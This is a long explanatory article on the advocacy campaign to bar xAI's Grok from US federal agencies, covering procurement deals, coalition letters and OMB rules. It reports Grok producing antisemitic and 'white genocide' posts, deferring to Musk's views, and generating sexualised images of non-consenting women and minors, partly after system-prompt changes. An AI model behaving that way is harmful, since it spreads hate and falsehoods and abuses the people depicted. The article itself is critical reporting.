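# The Public Citizen-led campaign to bar Grok from US federal agencies

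## How Grok entered the federal government

Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, has campaigned since August 2025 to keep the chatbot Grok out of US federal agencies. It has led coalitions of 25 to 32 organisations in writing to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets binding rules for how agencies buy and use AI. They mainly argue that Grok's outputs break the Trump administration's own rules for government AI. Grok is a large language model made by xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that by May 2026 belonged to SpaceX, his rocket company. xAI offers Grok on the social network X, in its own app, and to public agencies as "Grok for Government".

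Ralph Nader founded Public Citizen in 1971. The group says on its website that government "should work for the public, not corporations or industry". It was interested in Musk before it was interested in Grok, and published *Elon Musk Has Conflict of Interest at Over 70% of DOGE's Targets* while he was still leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team.

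The letters go to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), although the General Services Administration (GSA) made the deal with xAI. GSA is the government's central purchasing agency. It negotiates prices and terms, and each department then decides whether to order. OMB is part of the Executive Office of the President, and its memoranda bind the departments. The *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, the Department of Energy's list of its AI uses, exists to comply with one of them. So GSA could withdraw its offer of Grok, but only OMB, the president or an act of Congress could require every department to stop using it. The same division applies to America.gov, a chatbot for the public that the White House launched in September 2026. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that GSA runs the site and that President Trump's order gave OMB 90 days to tell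 agencies how to connect to it.

### The posts of May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering innocuous questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about violence against the country's white population. It also kept mentioning an anti-apartheid chant, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before every conversation. According to the company's statement, which Gizmodo reproduced, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy. xAI did not name the person responsible.

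The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the number of Holocaust deaths, and xAI did not clarify whether the May change had caused that too. Gonzales reported at the time that the company promised to publish its system prompts, review code changes more strictly and monitor the bot around the clock.

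The episode that most people associate with the campaign happened less than two months later, on 8 July. An X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently a troll, called children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok responded that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism", in one of several since-deleted posts that PolitiFact described. Grok also praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in other posts that day.

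xAI traced these posts to an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. The update did not touch the model. It altered software upstream of it, and so brought back a set of discarded instructions about how Grok should read X users' posts, in the account that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* relayed. Among them were "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post", according to Dataconomy. A bot with instructions to match the tone of a thread will match an extremist thread as well, and xAI acknowledged as much. There was a further change that anyone could read: shortly before the posts, xAI had added an instruction about politically incorrect claims to Grok's public prompt. Mahadevan, an expert whom PolitiFact interviewed, thought one such sentence could be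 enough to change a chatbot's replies fundamentally.

On 12 July, xAI wrote, "We deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company said it had deleted the old code and rebuilt the surrounding system, and it described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model".

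That last phrase matters because government departments buy access to the model rather than to the reply bot on X. If xAI's account is right and complete, the July fault was confined to one product on one social network and had no obvious route into a federal office. Musk's own remarks don't fit easily with that account. On the day of the apology, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post that Maginative reproduced. A few days earlier, he had given another explanation, that the bot was "too compliant to user prompts".

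Grok 4, which xAI launched days after the posts and GSA later offered to agencies, also had problems. xAI described two of them in a mid-July account quoted by Willison (2025). When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 had no answer, so it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and gave that. When users asked what it thought about a topic, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI responded to both problems by rewording the prompt. They were much less serious than the posts of 8 July, but they arose in the newer model when it had access to web search, not from discarded code on X. This suggests that the model was harder to separate from its surroundings than the apology implied. The July update had also run for 16 hours despite the round-the-clock monitoring that xAI had promised in May.

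### The Pentagon contract and the deal that fell through

On 14 July, two days after the apology, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million and was for developing "agentic AI workflows" (CDAO, 2025), meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. The ceiling is the most the department may spend under each contract, so the widely repeated figure of $200 million is not necessarily the amount xAI received.

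The company launched Grok for Government the same day and said that its products were now on GSA's purchasing schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers, so "every federal government department, agency, or office" could buy them. GSA programmers had already discussed adding Grok to a testing environment, and two sources told the trade publication FedScoop that the model already had approval for GSAi, the agency's in-house AI tool (*Elon Musk's Grok is now working with the US government*).

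Critics of the Pentagon award asked how xAI had come to be included. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, cited reports that the company was a "late-in-the-game addition under the Trump administration" and that nobody had considered it for such contracts before March 2025. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), from Warren's office, summarised her letter to the department, which asked how xAI's contract differed from the other three and who would answer for failures. All four companies got the same contract ceiling, and the other three were xAI's competitors. That makes it hard to read the programme as a favour to xAI, though it does not settle whether xAI earned its place.

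Meanwhile, xAI met setbacks on the civilian side. GSA was arranging partnerships with AI companies to offer their chatbots to every agency for a token price, and xAI was apparently in line for one. GSA staff had met xAI representatives on 4 June, and a service agreement on the website of the reseller Carahsoft was marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25". But when GSA announced on 5 August that it was adding Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its schedule, it did not name Grok. Later that month GSA opened USAi, a platform on which federal employees can try several companies' models, also without Grok. Carahsoft removed its federal Grok offering from its website.

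Wired reported in August that the xAI partnership had collapsed after the antisemitic posts. Two of its sources believed the posts were the reason, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract* recounted that Wired also drew on emails between GSA and several AI developers. GSA never confirmed the story. It said it was treating all companies equally and that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination". Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said an evaluation of Grok 3 and Grok 4 was still to come.

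The deal may have stalled because of Musk's feud with Trump and revived as the feud cooled, with safety mattering little. Musk had broken with Trump in June and even called for his impeachment, but by late September the two were shaking hands in public. However, the Pentagon signed with xAI during the feud, which weakens this explanation, and the sources who spoke to Wired had knowledge of the discussions, so the posts probably did play a part.

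### The OneGov agreement

Public Citizen's coalition sent its first letter in August. On 25 September GSA announced that it had reached an agreement with xAI after all, through OneGov, a programme that treats the federal government as a single customer.

The price was $0.42 per agency for 18 months, ending in March 2027. Each agency gets Grok 4 and the quicker Grok 4 Fast, plus training and help from xAI engineers in setting up the models. GSA also described an "upgrade path" to subscriptions in line with FedRAMP, the government's programme for vetting cloud services, and the Defense Department's Impact Levels, which grade services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The upgrade path did not include the approvals themselves, and xAI was still pursuing FedRAMP approval for highly sensitive work in May 2026.

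According to Carahsoft's *Procure xAI Grok Enterprise through GSA OneGov*, the OneGov offer runs from 17 September 2025 to 14 March 2027, one order covers an unlimited number of users in an agency, and the list price of an annual licence is $360. If each licence covers one person, an agency with a thousand users would pay $540,000 at list price over the 18 months, compared with $0.42 under OneGov.

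xAI's rivals had made similar offers. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents* that OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1 and Google 47 cents, and that Meta had agreed three days earlier to supply its Llama models free. GSA's claim that xAI had given it the lowest price to date is therefore true only if free deals are excluded. The discount is also no indication of Grok's quality, since every major supplier was close to giving its product away. The companies hoped that agencies would come to depend on the tools and later pay full rates. GSA's purchasing commissioner, Josh Gruenbaum, wanted "strong competition and market tension" between suppliers, which turning one of them away would have reduced.

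### Which agencies use Grok

A OneGov agreement lets federal agencies buy a product at a fixed price. Agencies do not have to order it, and their employees may not use it if they do. GSA said in September 2026 that it had launched the AI deals because agencies wanted to try new technologies before committing to a long acquisition. By then it credited the deals with expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, a figure that covers everyone who may use a tool, whether or not they do.

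Better evidence comes from the inventories of AI uses that agencies file with OMB. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, about twice the number for 2024, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Most entries leave out the supplier. Among the 400 or so that name one, Reuters found hardly any trace of xAI:

| Supplier | Uses in the 2025 inventories |
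|---|---|
| OpenAI models, including Microsoft Copilot | 234 |
| Google's Gemini and other Alphabet products | 33 |
| Anthropic's Claude | 26 |
| xAI's Grok | 3 |

The last figure is ambiguous because Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) gives three as both the total and the number in the part of the inventory that covers more ambitious applications. The entries in that part were limited tests or pilots at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and at the Election Assistance Commission. The article also names two users from the other part: the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Health and Human Services, where staff used Grok for tasks such as first drafts and social media posts. Grok's share is around one in a hundred by either count.

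Interviews also suggested that agencies made little use of Grok. The Department of Agriculture was sponsoring xAI's application for the higher security approval, yet three of its IT staff knew of nobody there who used the chatbot. In April 2026 xAI lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the bid failed because Grok had not met the department's requirements. Grok also came late to a market in which many offices already had Microsoft's Copilot, and a Pentagon source gave another reason for its low use, that it is "just not the best model out there". None of this shows that agencies avoided Grok because of the posts or the campaign.

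The inventories exclude the Pentagon, which added Grok to its own AI platform in early 2026, and usually omit uses related to national security. They can also miss civilian uses. DistilINFO noticed that the health department's list left out the Grok chatbot on its RealFood.gov website. Low figures for 2025 are also a poor guide to use in 2026. When America.gov opened on 29 September 2026, the US chief design officer, Joe Gebbia, said that Grok and Google's Gemini powered it. The site answers questions from anyone, without an account, on matters such as Medicare plans and voter registration, so it could expose far more people to Grok's output than all the office uses in the inventories. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) notes that the site does not prominently identify the models behind its answers, so visitors may not know that Grok is one of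 them.

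## The three letters and what they asked for

Public Citizen and its allies wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought, on 28 August 2025, 29 October 2025 and 2 February 2026. In August they asked OMB to ban Grok from the government. In October and February they asked it to suspend Grok until officials determined whether it met the administration's rules.

| Letter | Groups | New evidence | Main demand | Further requests |
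|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 32 | Posts of May and July; no published safety tests | Prohibit Grok across the government | None |
| October 2025 | 25 | OneGov agreement; Senate testimony by Trump's science adviser | Suspend Grok until a compliance determination | Say whether anyone evaluated it; publish safety tests; explain the contract |
| February 2026 | 30 | Sexualised images of women and children on X | Suspend Grok until a compliance determination | The same requests on evaluation and tests; a formal investigation; the legal basis for keeping Grok |

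### The August letter

In its August letter, written four weeks before the OneGov agreement, the coalition asked OMB to "explicitly prohibit Grok's use within the federal government" and to stop any purchase or deployment immediately (Public Citizen, 2025). The groups relied mainly on Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. They also cited M-25-21, OMB's memorandum on when agencies must stop using an AI system. They misnumbered the order as 14099 throughout and corrected this in October.

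Most of their evidence came from the posts of May and July, including "MechaHitler". They also listed climate-denial talking points, racist answers and nonconsensual sexual images, for which they cited a USA Today article from July. OMB had this complaint about sexual images four months before the scandal over them. The list also included an accusation that xAI itself had violated the Clean Air Act, with a footnote about gas turbines at its Memphis site.

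The groups also complained about missing evidence. xAI had released no safety testing, no agency had published an evaluation of Grok, and security researchers had called the model "easy to jailbreak", meaning easy to trick into ignoring its restrictions. This was arguably the stronger complaint, because xAI could say it had fixed the fault behind a bad post, but outsiders had no test results to verify the fix. J.B. Branch, Public Citizen's advocate on Big Tech accountability, wanted audits by third parties with no ties to the AI firms. He argued that existing auditors depend on the firms for contracts, according to FedScoop's *Advocacy groups urge OMB to bar Grok from federal government*.

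In one sentence of the letter, the groups extended their objection to all large language models, writing that until Congress passes robust legislation, "no LLM, including Grok, should be trusted for use by the federal government". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the letter. If no large language model is fit for government, Grok's record is not what disqualifies it, and OMB would also have to remove ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which GSA had added to its schedule that same month. The coalition left the claim out of both later letters.

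### Who signed

Color of Change, an online racial justice group, organised the August letter with Public Citizen. Forty-one groups signed at least one of the three letters, and 19 signed all three. Most are consumer, civil rights, environmental or pro-democracy groups, such as the Consumer Federation of America, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Stand.earth and Common Cause. Few work mainly on technology, though the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Distributed AI Research Institute do. Memphis Community Against Pollution, from the city where xAI runs its turbines, signed all three letters.

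Eleven of the August signatories did not sign in October, including Consumer Action, Kairos Action, PFLAG National and UltraViolet Action. Four groups joined: Oxfam America, the United Church of Christ's media justice ministry, the Center for Oil and Gas Organizing and Mossville Environmental Action Now. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Employment Law Project dropped out in February. UltraViolet and MPower Change returned, and five groups signed for the first time: the teachers' union AFT, Asian Americans Advancing Justice, the Center for Progressive Reform, Presente.org and the National Association of Voice Actors. The letters contain no explanation for these changes.

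Axios observed in August that most of the signatories object to many of Trump's policies, yet were using part of his administration's approach to AI to try to keep Grok out. Vought had signed the memoranda the groups were citing, so he would have had difficulty dismissing the standard as a liberal one. Branch told FedScoop that the government's interest in Grok "smacks of hypocrisy".

It also meant that the coalition was asking the government to enforce a standard that not all its members believed in. The August letter held Grok to an ideal of neutrality, but in the accompanying press release, Public Citizen's *New Letter Calls on OMB to Block Grok Implementation*, Portia Allen-Kyle, interim head of Color of Change, said, "The idea that AI is neutral is not only false, but dangerous". A group can consistently ask a government to follow a rule it thinks misguided, but these groups' objections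 to Grok were clearly wider than the ones they put to Vought.

### The OneGov agreement and the October letter

Public Citizen was still demanding a ban when GSA announced the OneGov agreement on 25 September. Branch said that day in Public Citizen's *GSA's Grok Agreement Invites Chaos, Bias, and National Security Risks* that the administration "must reverse course and bar Grok from federal use immediately". He argued that GSA's decision undermined public trust and the credibility of government operations.

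Five weeks later the coalition asked for less. In Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), the groups made four requests of OMB:

- suspend Grok under the OneGov contract until a "full compliance determination" under M-25-21 and M-25-22, OMB's memorandum on how agencies buy AI;
- say publicly whether anyone had evaluated Grok against the executive order;
- require publication of any safety tests, risk assessments and results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as a condition of buying it;
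- explain to Congress and the public how the contract fitted the administration's own rules.

The groups did not acknowledge that their demand had changed. They described the August letter as a call to "suspend and withdraw" Grok, which is milder than its actual wording. The new demand was easier to grant, because OMB could order a pause without first finding that Grok had broken a rule. But by making it, the coalition implicitly accepted that Grok might pass the review and stay in use.

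The OneGov agreement was the main new evidence. The groups called it a "multi-year contract", although it runs for 18 months. They noted that it was the longest OneGov deal for AI so far, which GSA had used as a selling point. They also quoted Senate testimony by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, which they took as an admission that Grok's reported behaviour violated the order.

A third item, a set of remarks by Musk, was weaker. The groups quoted him calling Grok "very dumb" as though he were admitting that it was inaccurate. But the article they cited was about his anger at Grok for using "reliable sources that disagree with his misinformation", according to its headline as quoted in the February letter. If the headline is right, Musk was complaining about a case where Grok had been accurate.

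The requested test results presumably existed, since an official had told FedScoop in September that GSA's safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met the agency's guidelines. GSA and OMB did not respond to questions about the October letter. xAI's press address sent an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", according to FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal*.

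### The sexualised images on X

In late December 2025, some adult-content creators asked Grok to make sexualised pictures of themselves as advertising on X. Almost immediately, other users began requesting such pictures of women who had not agreed to it, according to Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025), a post by a company that sells software for detecting AI-made images. Users needed no skill to do this, because they could ask Grok's account on X to put the woman in an existing photo into a bikini, and the account posted the altered picture publicly.

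Users asked Grok to show women in lingerie, in sexual poses, covered in liquid, or with black eyes or frightened faces. Hunter reported in the Washington Post article *X users tell Grok to undress women and girls in photos* that Grok would not show people naked but repeatedly dressed women in string or dental floss. One target was Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. Users altered photos of her, including one taken when she was 14. When she reported such posts, X deleted some and told her that others broke no rules. OpenAI and Google had much stricter limits on what their chatbots would produce.

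Requests multiplied after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In nine days, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The reporters used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

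The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X, gave a higher estimate. It classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from 11 days as sexualised. Its definition covered men and children as well as women, and included people in swimwear. From the sample, CCDH estimated a total of about three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. The figure for children rests on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports it as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which is a stronger claim than the sample can support.

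Other researchers used different methods:

- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined over 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. A Google model judged that 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger.
- Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

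The counts by Oh, CCDH and the Times all work out at more than 100 sexualised images a minute, but they do not show how many were nonconsensual. CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photos, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted, so its count of three million may include pictures people requested of themselves.

Musk at first put the responsibility on users, warning on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He also re-shared a picture of a toaster in a bikini with laughing emojis. On 8 January X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January X announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing, and declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual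 exploitation and nonconsensual nudity.

The restrictions had gaps. Once they were in place, Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikini images but still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits, Conger and colleagues found, and the rules did not cover Grok's own app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online on 15 January. MLex's *US states demand more action from X to halt nonconsensual images* (2026) reported that a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general pressed xAI to do more. According to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, they acknowledged that xAI's measures seemed to have reduced the volume of such images. In June, Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes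 of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

On 14 January Musk denied knowing of any "naked underage images" from Grok and put the number at "literally zero". *Musk denies awareness of Grok sexual underage images* pointed out that the denial was narrow because it did not cover bikini pictures or other sexualised edits. The denial is therefore compatible with CCDH's count and with Hunter's observation that Grok's account on X stopped short of nudity. It is harder to reconcile with Wired's earlier report that researchers who recovered about 800 items from Grok's website and app judged almost a tenth to show very young-looking people in sexual activity.

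TechCrunch reported that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and later restored it, and that the EU, Britain, India and South Korea were investigating by early February. California's attorney general also opened an inquiry. Britain's regulator published the latest update on its case on 14 October (Ofcom, 2026), and the European Commission had not decided its own case by early December. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok (Stanciuc, 2026).

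Some of the coalition's members had been campaigning separately against the images. The Consumer Federation of America had led 15 groups in a complaint about xAI's image and video tool in August 2025. In January it asked federal and state enforcers to act, arguing that the images resulted from "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company (Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs* (2026)). UltraViolet led 28 groups in asking Apple and Google to drop Grok and X from their app stores.

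### The February letter

The images were the main new evidence in Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026). The groups wrote that Grok had reportedly made about one nonconsensual sexual deepfake per minute "on December 28, 2025 alone". They cited Hunter, whose article does not mention that date and says Copyleaks estimated this rate for "one point last week". Copyleaks had briefly browsed Grok's public photo tab on 31 December and counted pictures of seemingly real women with no clear sign of consent.

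The groups misdated the estimate and treated a brief observation of a feed as if it covered a whole day. The date may come from a widely quoted apology posted on Grok's profile for a sexualised image of two young girls generated on 28 December. The mistake did not inflate the scandal, since The Times and CCDH had published far higher figures eleven days before the letter, although those figures did not measure consent.

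It is less clear how much the images reveal about the product that agencies use. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that they came from Aurora, an image generator that xAI pairs with Grok. The OneGov agreement offers Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, so an official who drafts a memo with Grok 4 is not using the feature that undressed people on X. The coalition argued that the images reflected "systemic failures" in xAI's ability to enforce basic protections. That is a fair inference about the company, given the incidents since May, but indirect evidence about the models in federal offices. Test results for those models would be better evidence, and the groups had been asking for them since October.

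They now made five demands. They again asked OMB to suspend Grok pending a compliance determination, to disclose all safety testing, and to say whether anyone had evaluated the model, this time against OMB's risk standards as well as the executive order. They also asked for a formal investigation into Grok's safety failures and the purchasing process that had allowed it into government. In October they had asked for an explanation of the contract, but they now asked OMB to explain the legal basis for keeping Grok available.

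Elsewhere in the letter, the groups went further than these demands, writing that the rules supported "the complete removal of Grok from the OneGov contract" and calling it alarming that OMB had not told agencies to decommission the model. TechCrunch used the stronger version in its headline, *Coalition demands federal Grok ban over nonconsensual sexual content*. Branch was milder when speaking to TechCrunch, saying the administration should "take a pause" and check again whether Grok met its standards. The coalition was formally asking for a review, though it evidently still wanted Grok removed.

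Public Citizen presented the letter to the press as a warning about the Pentagon, which had said in January that Grok would handle classified documents on the Pentagon's network. In the press release, *New Letter Warns Next Grok 'Mistake' Could Be Leaked National Security Files*, Branch said that Grok had already digitally undressed women on X and warned that its next failure "could compromise national security". The letter itself doesn't mention the Pentagon or classified documents, and it mentions national security only once, at the end of a list. The release also credits "30+ organizations and AI experts", but 30 organisations and no individuals signed the letter.

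In the TechCrunch interview, Branch asked why anyone would want a model that experts had declared unsafe "handling the most sensitive data we have". He also worried that a biased model could do disproportionate harm in civilian departments dealing with housing, labour or justice. He suggested that the administration overlooked Grok's faults because its "anti-woke" brand suited the administration's philosophy, but he offered no direct evidence of that motive. Andrew Christianson, a former National Security Agency contractor whose company builds AI agents for classified settings, objected instead that the Pentagon cannot inspect the inner workings of a closed model. His objection also applies to Google's Gemini, which Grok was joining on the same network.

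## Does Grok break the government's own AI rules?

The coalition built up its legal argument over the three letters. In full, it runs:

1. Executive Order 14319 allows agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.
2. Grok's false, racist and partisan answers show that it is neither, and the White House science adviser has acknowledged this.
3. Under M-25-21, agencies must stop using an AI system if they cannot mitigate its risks, and under M-25-22 the AI they buy must meet the same standard.
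4. GSA had to publish a determination on Grok and did not.
5. OMB must therefore remove Grok, or at least suspend it until someone has checked it against the rules.

The campaign's claim about truthfulness holds for several of Grok's answers. Its claim about M-25-21 is much weaker, because the memo's duty to stop using an AI system applies only to a narrow class of uses that excludes most office work.

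### Truth and neutrality

Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. Agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" its two principles. One of these, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This principle applies regardless of the developer's intentions.

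The neutrality rules require models to be nonpartisan and not to slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them. A slanted answer does not prove a breach of this last rule unless someone can show that the developer intended the slant.

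| Grok's output | Truth-seeking | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about the Holocaust death toll | Fails | Intent unknown |
| "White genocide" remarks | Fails | Probably fails, unless an unauthorised change does not count |
| Climate-denial talking points | Fails | Intent unknown |
| Antisemitic posts of July 2025 | Fails where Grok made factual claims | Not neutral, but intent disputed |
| Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions | Depends on the answer | Not neutral, but intent unknown |
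| Sexualised images | Not relevant | Not relevant |

The "white genocide" episode is the best evidence of intent, because xAI itself said someone had changed the prompt to force a particular political answer. xAI's instruction about politically incorrect claims was also deliberate, but the company had published it, and the order lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt. A developer could apparently give a model a political slant and still comply with the rule on intent if it did so openly.

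The order does not set a maximum error rate for truthfulness. OMB had to "account for technical limitations" in its guidance, so one false answer presumably does not disqualify a model, since that would rule out every model. But Trump justified the order with three isolated incidents. In one, a model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. In another, a model's answer was that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. If incidents like these are evidence of bias, Grok's posts are too. The coalition did not make this argument, which would have helped its case.

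Even a clear breach would not remove Grok at once. Agencies enforce the order through contract terms, and a vendor gets "a reasonable period to cure" a fault before an agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning. xAI would say it fixed the July fault within days. The order also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so Public Citizen could not sue on the order alone.

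### What Kratsios told the Senate

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, testified to the Senate on 10 September 2025, two weeks before GSA announced the OneGov agreement. In October the groups wrote that his statements "amount to an official acknowledgment" that Grok's outputs violated the order. The official transcript, *Senate Hearing 119-284*, only partly supports their claim.

Their best evidence is his exchange with Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat. She described Grok's antisemitic conspiracy theories and asked him to promise that agencies would not use AI that promoted them. He first gave a general answer about the order. When she pressed him, he said that her examples "obviously aren't true seeking and accurate" (presumably a transcription error for "truth-seeking") and that Trump had signed the order to help avoid such behaviour. He attached no condition to this,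 but he was judging the outputs she had described and did not say that agencies were barred from buying the model.

Kratsios was more guarded with Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Markey asked whether it would count as ideological bias if an AI system stated that its developer had intentionally trained it to adopt a political viewpoint. Kratsios said yes, "if the model wasn't true seeking or accurate". Markey then read out a post in which Grok had written, "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right." Public Citizen's October letter presents the earlier, conditional answer as a response to this post. Kratsios's actual response also began with "Yes", but he went on to talk about models that fell short of a standard "defined by the guidance that has yet to be promulgated". The post was also weak evidence of how xAI trained Grok, because a chatbot's account of its own training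 is unreliable.

Kratsios did not name Grok in any answer the letter quotes. Yet Public Citizen claimed, in a statement carried by Common Dreams, that he had "said multiple times" that Grok violates the order. The October and February letters also list Holocaust denial among the conduct he supposedly condemned, although nobody mentioned it in those exchanges. His reply to Rosen is awkward for the administration, but it is not a finding that Grok breaks the rules, because the order leaves that decision to agency heads.

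### The duty to stop using risky AI

The coalition's argument about risk comes from one paragraph of M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). If agencies cannot properly mitigate the risks, they "must cease the use of the AI". The paragraph is about high-impact AI, although the quoted words could apply to any AI system when read out of context. OMB adds that safeguards should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use". The law firm Hunton also reads the duty as one to "cease or pause use of high-impact AI" that does not meet the memorandum's minimum requirements.

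Public Citizen's February letter describes a broader duty to discontinue AI whenever "foreseeable risks of severe harm" cannot be mitigated. OMB's paragraph does not contain that wording. The groups relied on the letter's version to argue that Grok had to be suspended because of the sexualised images.

OMB's appendix defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety, so the same model can be high-impact in one office but not another. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum safeguards, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", but it does not have to drop the product everywhere.

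The groups also claimed in October that GSA "is required to publish a determination of its assessment of Grok". They had a good case for asking GSA to publish its assessment, but M-25-21 did not require it to. The memo requires agencies to publish summaries of determinations about uses of AI. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, and an official who decides that one of them is not must record that determination in writing. Negotiating a price for Grok did not involve such a decision. Agencies also had until 3 April 2026, two months after the coalition's last letter, to publish their summaries and document their safeguards.

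### An example: emails and benefit claims

Suppose a benefits agency buys Grok to help its staff draft emails. An employee reads each draft and sends, edits or deletes it. The agency doesn't use the drafts to decide anyone's rights, so the minimum safeguards do not apply. It must still list the use in its inventory and protect personal data. If Grok produces an antisemitic draft, M-25-21 does not require the agency to stop using Grok, though its managers may well want to.

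The agency then has Grok rank disability claims by how likely they are to be valid, and staff reject most of those near the bottom. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding requests for benefits, and an employee's signature on each rejection does not change that. The agency must now:

- test Grok before using it, if necessary by querying it and studying its answers;
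- write an impact assessment, have someone outside the project review it, and get an official to sign for the risk;
- monitor the results and train the staff who use them;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give claimants a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- take feedback from users and the public.

In July 2025, Grok linked Jewish-sounding surnames to political extremism, so a sensible tester would submit identical claims under different surnames and compare the rankings. If the rankings changed with the surname and the agency could not fix this, it would have to stop using Grok to rank claims, but could still use it for emails.

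The agency could also avoid the safeguards in some cases. Its chief AI officer could waive a safeguard in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer would have to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency would have to publish a summary. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the officer certifies them.

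America.gov, where Grok helps answer the public's questions, is harder to classify. A wrong answer about a Medicare plan could cost someone money, but the agency might not base any decision on it.

### Rules that came after the deal

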